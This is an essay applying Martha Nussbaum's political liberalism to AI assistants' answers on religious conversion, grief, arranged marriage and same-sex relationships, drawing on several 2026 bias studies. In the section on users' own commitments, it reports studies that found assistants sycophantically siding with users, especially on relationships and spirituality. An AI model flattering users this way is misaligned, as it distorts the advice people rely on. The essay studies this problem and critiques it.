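Wingate wants "zero bias", but he also wants assistants to be honest about controversy, and these aims can conflict. A developer could even out the scores by training its assistant not to mention shunning, but this would make the user's answer more balanced but worse. It would be better to tell her the facts about shunning, include the group's own explanation, and give equally relevant facts to users considering the opposite change.

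The consortium has its own interests in this subject. According to Sinai and Synapses, the idea for it came from the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, and Brigham Young University belongs to the same tradition. These ties are a reason to look carefully at how the researchers chose and scored the questions. But the paper reproduces some of the answers in full, so readers can see without relying on the scoring that Grok treated the Catholic and the Buddhist differently.

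### What a single user sees

Applying Nussbaum's argument to these results extends it beyond what she has written. An established church ranks people publicly, but a user who asks about changing religion sees only one answer, so she doesn't know that the assistant would have been warmer if she were converting in the opposite direction.

Suppose a bank's software charges Methodists slightly more for loans, and nobody has compared the rates. The bank treats every Methodist unfairly, but it has not told anyone that Methodists count for less. If the statistical pattern in assistants' answers is a wrong, it looks more like the bank's wrong than like the wrong of establishing a church.

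One might reply that a hidden slant is worse than an open one. Israelsen and colleagues cite research on discrimination suggesting that people can blame open prejudice on the prejudiced person but may blame themselves for subtle unfairness. A woman whose assistant responds coldly to her interest in the Jehovah's Witnesses may conclude that she is being foolish. This could do her real harm by discouraging her, but a mistaken answer about a career could discourage her in the same way.

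The study also does not show how much the answers influence people, because the researchers did not measure whether anybody changed their mind. They did find familiar techniques of persuasion, such as appeals to authority and suggestions of small first steps, in the 28 answers that the human raters scored. Christopher Helland, a sociologist of religion quoted in Brown's *Is AI really neutral about religion?* (2026), expects assistants to gain influence as people use them repeatedly and come to trust them. Even if he is right, influence on conversions would not by itself establish the wrong that Nussbaum describes, because she does not think equal respect guarantees every doctrine an equal chance of keeping its followers.

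Her argument applies more directly to the wording of particular answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended mainline Protestantism to an agnostic partly because it emphasises social justice and inclusivity "over rigid dogma". An evangelical could notice the comparison from this answer alone, without seeing the 3,639 others. Gemini also told a Hindu that becoming a Bahá'í would be "a harmonious spiritual evolution, not a rejection of your past". That is close to what Bahá'ís believe about earlier religions, but many Hindus would not accept that their religion is a stage on the way to another.

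Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers favored a different side. Its answer to an agnostic interested in the Latter-day Saints mentioned that the church encourages people to pray for confirmation, and included advice to think critically about that method. Its answer to a Bahá'í drawn to Hinduism raised the question of whether the attraction reflected an emotional state rather than theological truth. A public school teacher who talked like this would come close to telling pupils that reason is a better guide to religion than faith, which Nussbaum thinks a teacher must not do.

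The study's measures would not detect this problem in a model that treated every user the same way. An assistant could tell everyone, including people moving towards atheism, to distrust their feelings and test their beliefs by argument. It would show no asymmetry, but it would still have sided with reason over faith. Even an assistant with a very uneven record might say nothing in a particular conversation that anyone could reasonably take as a judgment of their worth. So a developer that wanted to follow Nussbaum would have to read the answers as well as count them.

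### Would an informed observer see a ranking?

The informed observer in O'Connor's endorsement test could know about the 3,640 answers, and so could recognise one cold reply as part of a pattern. Nobody could see that pattern in 2025, but the paper has been public since May 2026 and newspapers have reported it, so the pattern can now affect how people reasonably understand an answer.

But an informed observer would also know how companies make these models, and that different models favour different religions. She would have little reason to think that OpenAI had decided Buddhists were inferior, or that Anthropic had decided they were superior. Jehovah's Witnesses would have a stronger case, because every model treated them the same way. The observer might still conclude that the companies had absorbed a common prejudice without endorsing it.

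Wingate thinks this is roughly what happened. Early language models were badly biased against Jews and Muslims. In tests of GPT-3 that Israelsen and colleagues describe, 66% of the model's completions about Muslims mentioned violence, compared with 5% to 15% for other religions. The companies worked to correct this bias. Wingate guesses that nobody did the same for Jehovah's Witnesses, who attract plenty of hostile writing online, or for atheists, whom many people online accuse of having no morals.

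The paper gives later training a larger role. Differences between models, including in how they treat particular religions, accounted for about 36% of the variation in scores. The researchers doubt that such differences come only from the text the models were first trained on. Raters who liked cautious or warm answers could have produced the differences without thinking about religion, so they need not have been intended.

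On Nussbaum's account, a policy's message is what people can reasonably understand it to mean, so good intentions alone don't excuse a government. But a policy is something a government has adopted. If wind blew some letters off a town's welcome sign and the remaining ones spelled an insult to Catholics, the town would not have ranked a Catholic visitor. She would have a complaint if the council saw the sign and left it up for years.

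Developers who have read the research may now be in that council's position. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that the consortium had not yet approached the companies with its results, although it had given Anthropic some feedback on the document of principles it writes for Claude. A company that learns its assistant is harsher to Jehovah's Witnesses than to anyone else can correct this, or can defend the difference by citing facts such as shunning. If it does neither, Jehovah's Witnesses have some reason to think that prejudice against them matters less to the company than prejudice against other people. That reason would be much stronger if the company fixed a similar problem for every other group.

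Accusing the companies of that would be premature. The models in the study included GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3, and companies have released others since. Wingate told the interviewer that he had not yet run the consortium's other test on newer models. The conversion results are therefore evidence about assistants in the spring of 2026, and a user who asks the same question today may get a different answer.

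## A user who asks for advice on grief, marriage or purpose

A man whose father has just died may ask an assistant how to get through the next few months, without mentioning religion. The answer might suggest a therapist, a support group, exercise and old friends. That advice contradicts no religious belief, but a believer might notice that it leaves out prayer and his priest. Wingate, Carty and colleagues tried to measure how often assistants leave religion out of answers like this one in *Omissive Bias in Religious Representation* (2026). They call a model's systematic failure to bring up a relevant perspective *omissive bias*.

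### One answer in twelve

The researchers asked 27 models the same 150 questions, once each, with a blank system prompt. The questions covered topics such as grief, addiction, marriage and honesty, and none was directly about religion. Two examples are "How can I save my marriage from infidelity?" and "What happens after we die?"

Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for religious content. The researchers counted every score above 0 as 1, so an answer that included a rabbi in a list of people to call counted as much as one devoted to religion. The average was 0.084, or about one answer in twelve. Most models scored close to 0.1, but Grok 4.20 mentioned religion noticeably more often. Wingate told Sinai and Synapses that Chinese models and open-weight models, which anyone can download, behaved a little more like Grok. He has considered whether other companies' training suppresses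 religion, but he has no evidence that it does.

Wingate and colleagues asked 1,125 American adults whether they expected answers to refer to religion. Each adult rated ten questions from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely yes"). Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) gives figures for three themes, from published results for fourteen of the models.

| Theme | People expected religion | Models mentioned religion | Gap |
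|---|---|---|---|
| Grief and loss | 59% | 16% | 43 points |
| Family, parenting and forgiveness | 55% | 10% | 45 points |
| Ethics, such as lying to friends | 45% | 5% | 40 points |

The safer finding from Wingate and colleagues is that models seldom mentioned religion on any theme. Their paper is inconsistent about which themes prompted it most. In the abstract, they conclude that models bring up religion more readily for abstract questions about meaning and death than for practical troubles such as grief, which would suggest that models treat religion as a subject for philosophers and not as something people use. But in the results section they report relatively high scores for grief and low ones for meaning and purpose, and grief has the highest rate in the table. In the discussion they sort the questions into differently named categories, which may explain the conflict.

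The researchers do not interpret this as anti-religious bias. A less cautious member of the team, the Notre Dame priest John Paul Kimes, warns in a Brigham Young University press release of what happens when AI "actively excludes religious voices". The benchmark counts mentions, so it cannot show that anyone excluded them on purpose. Wingate suspects that nobody designed the behaviour or tested for it.

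### How the researchers chose the questions

The team began with 343 questions and kept the 150 where people's expectations and the models' answers differed most. Choosing questions this way makes the average gap larger, so its size describes these 150 questions and not everyday advice in general. The direction of the gap is probably right, because models generally left religion out across the full set too.

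Of the 150 final questions, 109 came from real ChatGPT conversations and 41 from religious contributors, including 26 from Latter-day Saint materials. The researchers had told the model that filtered the conversations to keep a question only if religion would very likely be an important or natural part of a strong answer. So the benchmark starts from a judgment that religion belongs in these answers, and most of the support for that judgment has to come from the survey.

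The scoring may overcount religion in some answers and undercount it in others. Wingate and colleagues count meditation as a religious practice, although many people meditate for secular reasons, such as lowering their blood pressure. Their instructions to Gemini list prayer, repentance and holy texts but not meditation, so it is unclear whether Gemini counted a breathing exercise as religious. If it did, the models mentioned religion even less than the score suggests. But Gemini may also have been too strict. The paper gives GPT-5.4's advice to someone who had made many mistakes in the past year as an example of an answer with no religion in it. That answer recommends talking to a "therapist, counselor, spiritual advisor, or trusted mentor", and a spiritual advisor seems very similar to a religious leader.

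The survey asked participants to think about questions that might come up "between two ordinary people" and whether they would expect religion in the answer. It did not ask about AI. An atheist in a devout town could truthfully say yes because her neighbours constantly bring up God, even though she wishes they wouldn't. The average rating was around 3, or "maybe", so percentages like those in the table depend on how one counts people who were unsure. Participants who were more religious expected more religion, but non-religious participants also gave moderate ratings. All of the participants were American, and an assistant's users in Sweden or Indonesia might expect something quite different.

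To detect the wrong that Nussbaum describes, researchers would have to ask believers what they take silence about religion to imply, as they would with official symbols. Even a perfect survey of what believers expect would not be enough, because a widow may expect a friend to mention church and be mildly surprised when he doesn't, without concluding that he looks down on churchgoers.

### Silence from a government and silence from an adviser

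A state can usually avoid giving advice on grief, marriage or purpose. Catholics don't take a tax office's silence about how to grieve as a sign that it has a low opinion of the Mass. Nussbaum's schoolteacher can describe what people believe about God and move on to the next lesson.

An assistant has less room to stay silent because the user has asked it what to do. A refusal is little help to someone who can't sleep, and referring him elsewhere is also advice. So when the assistant leaves out religion, it is nearly always giving other advice, which the user may take as a view of what matters in life.

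Wingate and colleagues write that "Secularism is not necessarily neutrality". Whether they are right depends on what secularism means. The doctrine that people should live without religion is not neutral, but advice can also be secular because it doesn't mention religion. A Catholic can accept "Try to eat something, and don't make big decisions this month" as easily as an atheist can, much as Rawls hoped people with different beliefs could accept shared political principles. A believer may find such advice incomplete but has no reason to think it wrong.

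Other secular advice does take a side. If the assistant tries to comfort the grieving man by telling him that his father now lives on only in memory, it denies the resurrection. The benchmark records whether a religious word appears, so it would give that answer the same zero as the advice about eating. For this purpose, it is more important whether the answer presupposes that religion is false.

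Lists of people to turn to are harder to judge. According to Axios, Wingate says that assistants send users to parents, teachers, friends and therapists but not to "a pastor, a rabbi, an imam, or a spiritual leader". If a hospital noticeboard gave numbers for the social worker, the psychologist and three support groups but not for the hospital's own chaplain, a patient could fairly ask why. Listing the chaplain would not commit the hospital to any view about God. *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) describes chaplains in hospices and the military who serve in multifaith and secular roles, and whose work includes listening and asking questions as well as prayer.

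The noticeboard is a single public list, though, while a user sees one answer, which has to leave out most of what might help him, probably including poetry and gardening. As with the conversion study, the pattern is visible only to somebody who collects thousands of answers, so it is hard to read one list without a priest as a statement about believers. It would be easier if the user asked specifically who could help him forgive himself and the assistant suggested ten kinds of helper, none of them religious.

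Some omissions are defensible. Wingate and colleagues fault GPT-5.4 for answering the benchmark question "How old is the universe?" with 13.8 billion years and not mentioning creation narratives. About 65% of the survey's participants expected the answer to include religion. But Rawls treats the main conclusions of science as common ground, and adding Genesis to a measurement would suggest that the two were rival estimates. A user who wants to know how believers reconcile the two accounts can ask.

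Wingate proposes a modest remedy. He told Sinai and Synapses that he would have liked a closing sentence that mentioned religious perspectives on the question and offered to explore them. He also has a reason that does not depend on any doctrine, which is his worry that assistants make people lonelier. A congregation consists of actual people, who may bring food after a funeral.

Nussbaum's argument does not rule out such a sentence, because mentioning that churches exist does not amount to recommending belief. It also leaves the choice to the user, which an unprompted passage of scripture would not. The wording still matters, because "you could speak to your pastor" assumes the user is Christian. Not every believer wants the offer, either. Some people quoted in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026), which examines online discussions about confiding in chatbots, question whether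 AI should help shape moral or religious beliefs at all. They may see an assistant's silence about God as proper restraint.

### Advice to follow your heart

An answer can also promote an ideal of life without touching on religion. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, gave three models ten personal dilemmas, as if from users in ten countries, and collected 840 answers. In one dilemma, the user's family has found them a suitable spouse. The user feels no emotional connection to this person, but the family says that feelings grow after commitment and has begun making plans.

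Another model scored how strongly each answer emphasised autonomy, from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 averaged about 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 4.4. On a related scale from collectivist to individualist, the answers averaged 0.76 points more individualist than people in the user's country, judging by the World Values Survey. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at 1.85 points.

This is weaker evidence than it looks that assistants promote something close to Raz's ideal, because the autonomy score mixes two things that Nussbaum separates. An assistant that says "The decision is yours" is recognizing an adult's freedom to choose. If it says "You should live by your own choices", it is expressing a comprehensive doctrine, because it is making a claim about what kind of life is best. Both answers would probably score close to 5.

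The comparison with national values is weaker still. Jeripity Venkata used each country's attitudes to divorce as the benchmark for the arranged marriage case, but someone can think that divorce is wrong and also that parents should not pick husbands. The study has one author and used only ten prompts, which were translated by machine. It also found an exception that counts against the models holding a consistent doctrine. When a user wanted to challenge a manager's bad decision, the models were slightly more deferential than the survey predicted, though an assistant that believed people should direct their own lives would presumably apply that belief to work as well.

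van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, adds a further complication. He compared four inexpensive, widely used models with the top-voted comments on 11,565 posts to a Reddit forum about relationships. The commenters readily told people to leave their partners. On posts about matters such as abuse, where commenters overwhelmingly agreed, the models recommended leaving only about half as often. They tended to validate the user's feelings and suggest reflection or better communication.

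So these models did not simply urge people to break free. Still, van Nuenen calls their default "a portable alternative, not a neutral one", which seems right. A gentle answer that keeps returning to the user's feelings implies that her feelings are the main thing to consider. The forum is not neutral either. Van Nuenen points out that its commenters assume a person who leaves has money and somewhere to go.

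An assistant can take a position through the label it gives a problem, before it offers any advice. One of the posts came from a nineteen-year-old woman with severe anxiety about large groups, whose boyfriend insisted on spending every weekend with his family. When van Nuenen had the four models classify it, one labelled it "boundary violations", and the others used more neutral labels about family conflict, family disapproval or unequal effort. In some families spending weekends together is normal, and an assistant that calls it a violation has taken a position on how much relatives may ask of one another.

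### Whether to obey a parent about marriage

Suppose a 26-year-old woman writes that her parents have chosen a husband for her. She respects him but does not love him. She believes that God wants her to honour her parents, and she asks whether she should obey them.

An assistant could tell her that it is her life and that a marriage means something only if she chooses it for herself. This is a claim about what makes a marriage, and to some extent a life, worth having, and she may well reject it, even though many people would consider it common sense. An assistant that gives this answer endorses a comprehensive doctrine in which self-direction is best.

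The assistant could instead tell her that her parents' judgment is a better guide than her feelings and that a good daughter obeys. This would also endorse a comprehensive doctrine, and her being religious does not excuse it. She said she should honour her parents, but the assistant would be deciding for her that honouring them means obeying them.

The assistant could instead start from what she said. It could ask whether honouring her parents, as she understands it, requires her to marry this man, what her parents see in him, and whether there is somebody in her religious community whose judgment she trusts. Of the three answers, only this one avoids endorsing a comprehensive doctrine, because she could still accept or refuse the marriage without the assistant having told her which kind of life is better.

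A critic might say that this approach brings back self-direction, because it treats her as the judge of what her commitments require. The objection has some merit. If the assistant kept pressing her for a reason that did not depend on faith, it would be siding with reason over faith, which Nussbaum says a schoolteacher must not do. But the woman asked the question, and she has to do something next, even if that is leaving the decision to her father. If she says she wants to do that, the assistant can help her think about how to tell him.

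Whichever answer it gives, the assistant can add that nobody may force her to marry. This freedom is part of what Rawls and Nussbaum call political autonomy, and it does not imply that women who accept their parents' choice live worse. If she had written that a woman's wishes count for nothing, the assistant would not have to reason from that premise as it would from others. Nussbaum's state affirms that citizens are equal, and an assistant built on Nussbaum's principles could do the same.

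The first two answers both favour a doctrine, but they do not necessarily rank people. A friend might say "it's your life" to the woman and mean only that he disagrees with her parents. Other wording could be worse: "Healthy adults make their own decisions" implies that the woman, her mother and everyone else who defers to family are unhealthy or childish. If an assistant answered like that by default, people who live under an authority they accept would have some reason to feel that its maker regards them as people who need treatment. This extends Nussbaum's argument to a company, which raises doubts about influence and authority.

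Starting from the user's commitments also has a practical weakness, because assistants tend to agree with people. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. An automatic grader found sycophancy in 9% of those conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some, Claude agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side.

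The woman's parents are not in the conversation either. A sycophantic assistant may tell her that her faith permits her to refuse if she hints that she wants to, and the opposite if she hints that she wants to accept. This flatters her but doesn't help her reason from her commitments. Anthropic used such cases to make training examples, and reports that its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor.

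### Users who say what they believe

The benchmark's users said nothing about themselves, but most models will talk about religion once somebody mentions it. When Israelsen and colleagues had a simulated Catholic tell Llama 4 Maverick that she felt drawn to agnosticism, it suggested exploring her doubts "through prayer, scripture, and discussions with spiritual leaders or mentors". A Catholic who wanted to stay might have welcomed this, but this user was being advised to consult the religion she was thinking of leaving.

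So an assistant can tailor its answer to a user's background and still not give the help the user wanted. Wingate expects that once a model knows a user is Jewish, it will give the Jewish perspective, and he would then judge whether it was a good Jewish answer. But a Jewish man who mentions his background while asking about grief may want to know about mourning customs, or may only be explaining why his relatives are in the house all week, so it would be safer to ask him.

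Jeripity Venkata's results show how labels encourage stereotypes, although they concern countries, not religions. When a question in Chinese also said that the user was from China, the average individualism score fell from 3.95 to 3.50. That might be reasonable, but all three models gave Japanese users more group-minded advice than surveys of Japanese people would predict, which suggests that the models relied on an outdated view of Japan.

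The most detailed evidence about religious labels comes from Khan, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Becomes Bias*. They had ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok write 432 short emails from a financial adviser to a client about buying shares, a house or life insurance. The adviser and the client could each be Christian, Muslim, Hindu or of no stated religion. Between 82% and 88% of the emails had some religious framing, depending on the model or the type of purchase, but none did when neither person had a stated religion.

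When only the adviser had a religion, the advice still drew on it in 21 of the 27 combinations of religion, purchase and model. A client who had said nothing about God might read that life insurance was a matter of Christian stewardship. Muslim and Hindu clients more often got deferential phrases such as "you may wish to consider", while Christians and clients without a stated religion more often got "you should".

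These results are less alarming than the study's title implies. A request for an email from "a Muslim financial advisor" to "a Christian client" practically invites the model to bring religion into the email, and the researchers counted almost any way of doing so as bias. Nobody in the experiment told an assistant about their own faith and asked for help. The researchers used free versions of the models in mid-2025 and did not measure whether clients liked or followed the advice.

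The models used the vocabulary of Islamic finance more often and more fluently than Hindu equivalents. Khan and colleagues also warn that tailored advice can leave out ordinary investments for Muslim clients who may not want only religiously compliant ones, in which case a Muslim who states his religion gets fewer options than someone who doesn't mention theirs. Their study examined framing, however, and did not test recommendations. They recommend neutral advice by default, with religious framing for clients who choose it.

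An assistant that tailors its answers to a user's faith also has to choose which version of that faith to use. Brown interviewed Raza Merchant, who built a chatbot for Shia Muslims because he thought general assistants often lacked the context to answer them accurately. Most Muslims are Sunni, but giving a Sunni answer to a Shia user who says "I'm a Muslim" may treat that user as an afterthought, even if the tailoring was meant to be considerate. The sociologist Christopher Helland points out that a chatbot made for one religion has a similar problem, since the group that trains it shapes how users understand the tradition.

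A user's opinions may change answers more than her background does. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that two models leaned further towards users' political views when they understood those views accurately, while demographic facts alone made no significant difference. Religion might work differently, but if it doesn't, a long conversation in which a user explains her beliefs could produce more flattery than the words "I'm Hindu".

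Tailoring can remove a ranking when the user has asked for it or has said which commitments she wants to reason from. An answer to the woman with the arranged marriage then takes seriously her duty to her parents, as an answer to a secular user with similar parents does his own reasons. The answers can differ greatly without placing either person above the other. Tailoring creates a ranking if one of them gets franker advice, more options or a better-informed answer because of the faith they named.

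The neutral default that Khan and colleagues recommend treats secular users as the normal case if believers have to mention their religion to get advice that fits their lives, while secular users get it without saying anything. A developer could reduce this difference by having the assistant ask everyone, when it matters to the answer, whether they want it to take any beliefs or traditions into account. A Sikh could then ask for advice that draws on her religion, and an atheist could ask for advice that leaves religion out.

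## A user who asks whether gay relationships are wrong

Two people ask an assistant, "Are gay relationships wrong?" One is a man who has lived with his boyfriend for eleven years. The other is a woman whose Pentecostal church forbids such relationships and whose brother has just told her he is gay. Neither tells the assistant anything else, so it has no reason to answer them differently.

If the assistant says yes, a man in a gay relationship learns that a product meant for everybody treats his home life as a wrong he commits every day. If it says no, a woman whose church teaches that gay relationships are wrong learns that the product treats her church as having misled her about sex and family. Either could take the answer as a judgment of people like them, and not only of an opinion they hold. Nussbaum's argument is most convincing when officials judge how people live, and an assistant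 that answers yes or no makes that kind of judgment.

Some gay users belong to a religion that teaches that gay relationships are wrong. A gay Catholic who has stayed celibate for thirty years because of his church's teaching might take a cheerful "no, of course not" to mean that he gave up love for nothing.

Answering either yes or no would contradict many people. Pew Research Center's *Americans Especially Likely to View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries. The share who called homosexuality morally unacceptable ranged from 5% in Germany and Sweden to 96% in Nigeria. It was a majority in six countries: South Korea, India, Kenya, Turkey, Indonesia and Nigeria.

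In the United States the share was 39% overall, 59% among Protestants and 34% among Catholics, so an assistant could not infer a user's view from knowing that she is Christian. Party matters about as much. Another report from Pew Research Center (2026) gives 59% for Republicans and 20% for Democrats.

Majorities don't settle what an assistant should say, at least on Nussbaum's principles. At least half of adults in every country surveyed thought it wrong for married people to have affairs, including nine in ten Americans. If a government declared that everyone in an open marriage lived badly, it would have public opinion behind it, but so have many established churches. (The survey did not ask about sex between unmarried adults.)

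### What a state says when it marries people

Nussbaum wrote about sexuality and public rank mainly in connection with same-sex marriage. In *From Disgust to Humanity* (2010), she compares sex with religion. Both are intimate, and for many people both are part of the search for the meaning of life, so people should have wide liberty in both as long as they respect the rights of others. She also thinks the comparison counts against establishment. Even if a state left everyone free, announcing that it preferred one kind of sexual life would "imply the inferiority of those not practicing the preferred style".

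Marriage was Nussbaum's main example. When she wrote *A Right to Marry?* (2009), gay sex was legal throughout the United States, but most states would not marry gay couples. She distinguishes three aspects of marriage. It brings civil benefits, such as tax and immigration rights, and it has a religious meaning for many couples. It also has an expressive aspect, because couples want the state to dignify their union.

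In a lecture reported in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Marriage, Defilement, and Disgust*, Nussbaum points out that murderers, racists and parents who fail to pay child support may all marry, provided they choose someone of the opposite sex. A marriage licence therefore doesn't certify good character, so refusing one to every gay couple can't be a judgment of their characters and instead singles them out as a class. She concludes in her essay, which Prop 8 Legal Commentary's *Martha Nussbaum, A Right to Marry?* (2009) reproduces, that the exclusion "demeans them and insults their dignity".

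In *Sexual Orientation and Constitutional Law*, a talk about the book, Nussbaum answers the usual objections to same-sex marriage. She compares the claim that it is immoral with Jewish arguments against eating pork, which give Jews a reason to avoid pork but don't justify banning it. She answers the claim that marriage exists for having children by pointing out that two seventy-year-olds may marry.

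The law professor Charles Fried raised a subtler objection, that state approval of same-sex marriage would make believers bless something they think evil. Nussbaum replies that religions disagree about it, and that her own, Reform Judaism, has long celebrated it. A state that followed Fried would therefore side with some believers against others. The state also licenses pork butchers, and nobody thinks this makes Jews approve of pork. Similarly, an assistant that helps two men plan their wedding makes no claim about God's view of it.

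But if marriage dignifies couples, it seems to rank them above people who live in other ways. When Smallwood asked Nussbaum about this in *Back Talk*, an interview in The Nation, she said that ideally the state should not dignify unions at all. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2011), she would have states perform civil unions and leave the rest to religious and other groups. But she would not let a state abolish marriage just to keep gay people out of it, as some Southern towns closed their swimming pools rather than integrate them. While the state offers marriage, it must do so "with an even hand".

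In *Obergefell v. Hodges* (2015), the US Supreme Court required every state to marry same-sex couples. *What's Wrong with Obergefell*, an article in the Cardozo Law Review, agrees that a marriage law based on the idea that straight relationships are more valuable makes gay people second-class citizens. But it argues that the Court treated families outside marriage similarly when it praised marriage as the ideal form of family life. An assistant trying to be kind could make the same mistake. If it reassured the man that gay relationships are fine because so many are committed and just like marriages, it would endorse an ideal that many gay and straight people do not share.

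A marriage ban denies gay couples benefits and also sends a message about them, while an assistant's answer can only send a message. The closest legal comparison is a state that gives gay couples every benefit of marriage but calls their unions something else. On Nussbaum's account, that state still ranks them below straight couples, because the different name has no purpose except to mark a preference.

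Some of Nussbaum's critics think the dispute is about what marriage is. Mere Orthodoxy's *The Politicization of Marriage* praises her essay but argues that the debate depends on whether two people's agreement makes a marriage or whether marriage is "something deeper". If it is, a state that marries two men has taken a side. Nussbaum can answer that a state willing to marry drunken strangers in Las Vegas was never following any church's account very closely. That is a fair point, but a state can still have a definition of marriage even if it applies it carelessly.

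Another dispute is about why people object. Case, in *A Lot to Ask*, reads Nussbaum as tracing all opposition to gay people's legal rights to disgust. The American Spectator's *The Politics of Humanity* replies that most religious opponents do not hate gay people and try to love the sinner while hating the sin. Motive affects how an assistant should treat the Pentecostal woman. If she sees her brother as contaminated, she hardly respects him as an equal. But Nussbaum's book allows that people may think others "wrong and sinful" and still respect them as fellow citizens. If the woman wants her brother to have the same rights she does, she can be ethically reasonable in Nussbaum's sense, and the assistant should show her doctrine the same restraint it shows anyone else's.

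### Equality, sin and evidence

An answer to the two users could contain three kinds of statement. Nussbaum's principles would have different implications for each kind, although applying them to assistants goes beyond what she says.

The claim that gay people are equal citizens belongs to the shared political morality, so the assistant could state it without hedging in Lagos as well as in Stockholm, however many people in either city agree. The assistant should not present the claim as a description of the law, because a user in a country that punishes gay sex needs to know that it does.

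The claim that gay relationships are good and the claim that they are sinful both belong to comprehensive doctrines. The assistant would therefore describe what people believe and why, as the schoolteacher does with questions about God.

Claims about health, children or attempts to change someone's orientation are matters of evidence. The American Psychological Association, for example, opposes such attempts because they put people at risk of harm. If the woman asks whether therapy could make her brother straight, the assistant should tell her what the research shows before discussing what churches teach. Some churches will dislike the answer, but giving it doesn't rank their members below other people, just as stating the age of the Earth doesn't.

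Facts do less to settle the moral question than people on either side tend to hope. In a discussion of human nature in *Liberalism, Development, and Gender*, Nussbaum writes, "We get norms from norms and not from the way things are." A church can accept that nobody chooses to be gay and still ask gay members to be celibate, and the man can justify loving his boyfriend without citing a study.

A claim that looks factual can also depend on a doctrine. Nussbaum says psychological research finds that children do just as well with same-sex parents, but adds that this holds when a child's welfare is defined in a nonreligious way. The finding doesn't cover whether a child is raised in the true faith, which some parents think matters most. An assistant can report the finding accurately if it says what the researchers measured.

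The line between equality and sexual ethics is least clear in marriage law. Nussbaum thinks equal citizenship includes civil marriage wherever the state offers it. The woman may want her brother to keep his job and his vote but not to be able to marry a man. An assistant that followed Nussbaum on marriage too would contradict the woman, though it would not have to say whom her church should marry.

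### A possible answer

A developer that wanted to keep these statements apart might aim for something like this:

> Gay people are everyone else's equals and deserve the same respect and legal rights. People disagree about whether gay relationships are morally right, mostly because they differ about religion and ethics. Many Christians, Muslims and Jews believe that sex belongs only in a marriage between a man and a woman. Many others, including believers in the same religions, think a gay relationship is as good as any other. I can explain the reasons on either side. If this is about you or someone close to you, we could also talk about that.

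The answer states equality early because it would sound like a consolation if it came after a debate about whether the man's life is acceptable. The answer leaves out health because neither user asked about it, and an unprompted assurance that gay people are not ill would raise the suspicion that they are. It mentions believers on both sides because otherwise the gay Catholic would conclude that he has to choose between being gay and being Catholic.

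The answer works fairly well for the woman. It includes her belief among the views that many people hold, and it requires her to accept only that her brother is her equal. She might wish the assistant had said that her church was right, but it didn't call her hateful or backward.

This answer works less well for the man. He asked, perhaps after a bad phone call with his father, whether there was something wrong with how he lives, and the assistant told him that opinions differ, whereas a friend would have said no.

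### Whether it demeans gay users to withhold a judgment

His complaint is about more than comfort. Few people would want an assistant to answer "Are interracial relationships wrong?" with a survey of views, yet people once gave religious reasons against those relationships too. Nussbaum cites a Virginia court's claim that God had put the races on separate continents so that they would not mix, and she writes that same-sex marriage "ought to look like the miscegenation issue". If the two cases are alike, presenting gay relationships as a topic on which people differ is itself an insult.

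Nussbaum draws the comparison to criticise laws, and she does not say that every church with a traditional view of sex is like a segregationist. A political liberal can distinguish the two doctrines. The idea of racial purity ranks people, since it treats one race as a source of contamination for another. A doctrine that confines sex to marriage between a man and a woman also forbids straight people to have sex outside marriage, and its followers can hold it without thinking gay people worth less.

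The man has good grounds to reply that the doctrine forbids him every relationship he could want, while it forbids straight people only some. He can add that segregationists also used to say that separate did not mean inferior. To decide between him and the political liberal, a developer has to judge what the doctrine implies about the people it restricts, and well-informed observers will disagree about that, much as they did about the cross in the desert.

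He could also test the assistant by asking whether straight relationships are wrong. If it answers "no" at once but lists opposing views when he asks about his own, he can see the difference by comparing the two answers. The users who asked about changing religion could not detect a slant so easily. The developer might defend the difference as accurate, because hardly anyone condemns straight relationships. But then whether members of a group have to read a debate about themselves depends on how many people condemn them.

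The developer can fix this by having the assistant report opinion in both cases without passing judgment. It could say that nearly all moral traditions accept straight relationships, though many limit them to marriage and some value celibacy more highly. People would find this reply odd, but that seems a minor drawback because the question is unusual too.

Another possible answer is that sexual orientation is not a moral issue, an option Pew's survey offered alongside "acceptable" and "unacceptable". This answer contradicts the Pentecostal woman as fully as "acceptable" would, because it denies that gay sex is a sin, even though it sounds like a refusal to judge. It can also disappoint the people it is supposed to defend.

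Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate survey questions, including this one. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra first chose "not a moral issue". Another model, Inkling, made the man's complaint more politely, objecting that this "risks sounding like an evasion" when the real question is whether to condemn people and their relationships. Terra agreed and switched to "morally acceptable". Qian had told the models to give their own views and chose the exchange to illustrate a rare kind of concession, so it isn't evidence of what either model tells an ordinary user.

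The best reason for gay users to prefer an assistant that withholds judgment is that its judgment might be unfavourable. In Indonesia, 93% of adults call homosexuality morally unacceptable, and a company that let its assistant take sides there would have a strong commercial reason to side with the majority. A gay man in Jakarta may be better off with a rule that the assistant never judges the morality of his relationship and always affirms his equality, provided the company keeps to both parts of that rule. If it stops affirming his equality where doing so is unpopular, the assistant will only describe the debate over whether his relationship is wrong.

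### "Your church is wrong" and "your relationship is wrong"

These two sentences differ in scope, although Nussbaum's comparison between sex and religion suggests that they should count equally, since each contradicts something central to a person's search for meaning. "Your church is wrong about gay relationships" rejects one teaching of a church that the woman may value for many other reasons. "Your relationship is wrong" condemns everything the man has built with his boyfriend. The equivalent for her would be to hear that her whole religion is a mistake.

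Gay people also have more reason to expect that a moral verdict will lead to worse treatment. Nussbaum's talk begins with a young man who knew, when he first had sex with other boys, that some people would find it disgusting. States cited such disgust to justify sodomy laws. When someone like him reads that his relationship is wrong, he has heard it before from people who could fire or arrest him. Laborde argues that the meaning of a public symbol depends partly on how vulnerable a group already is, which would support treating the two sentences differently.

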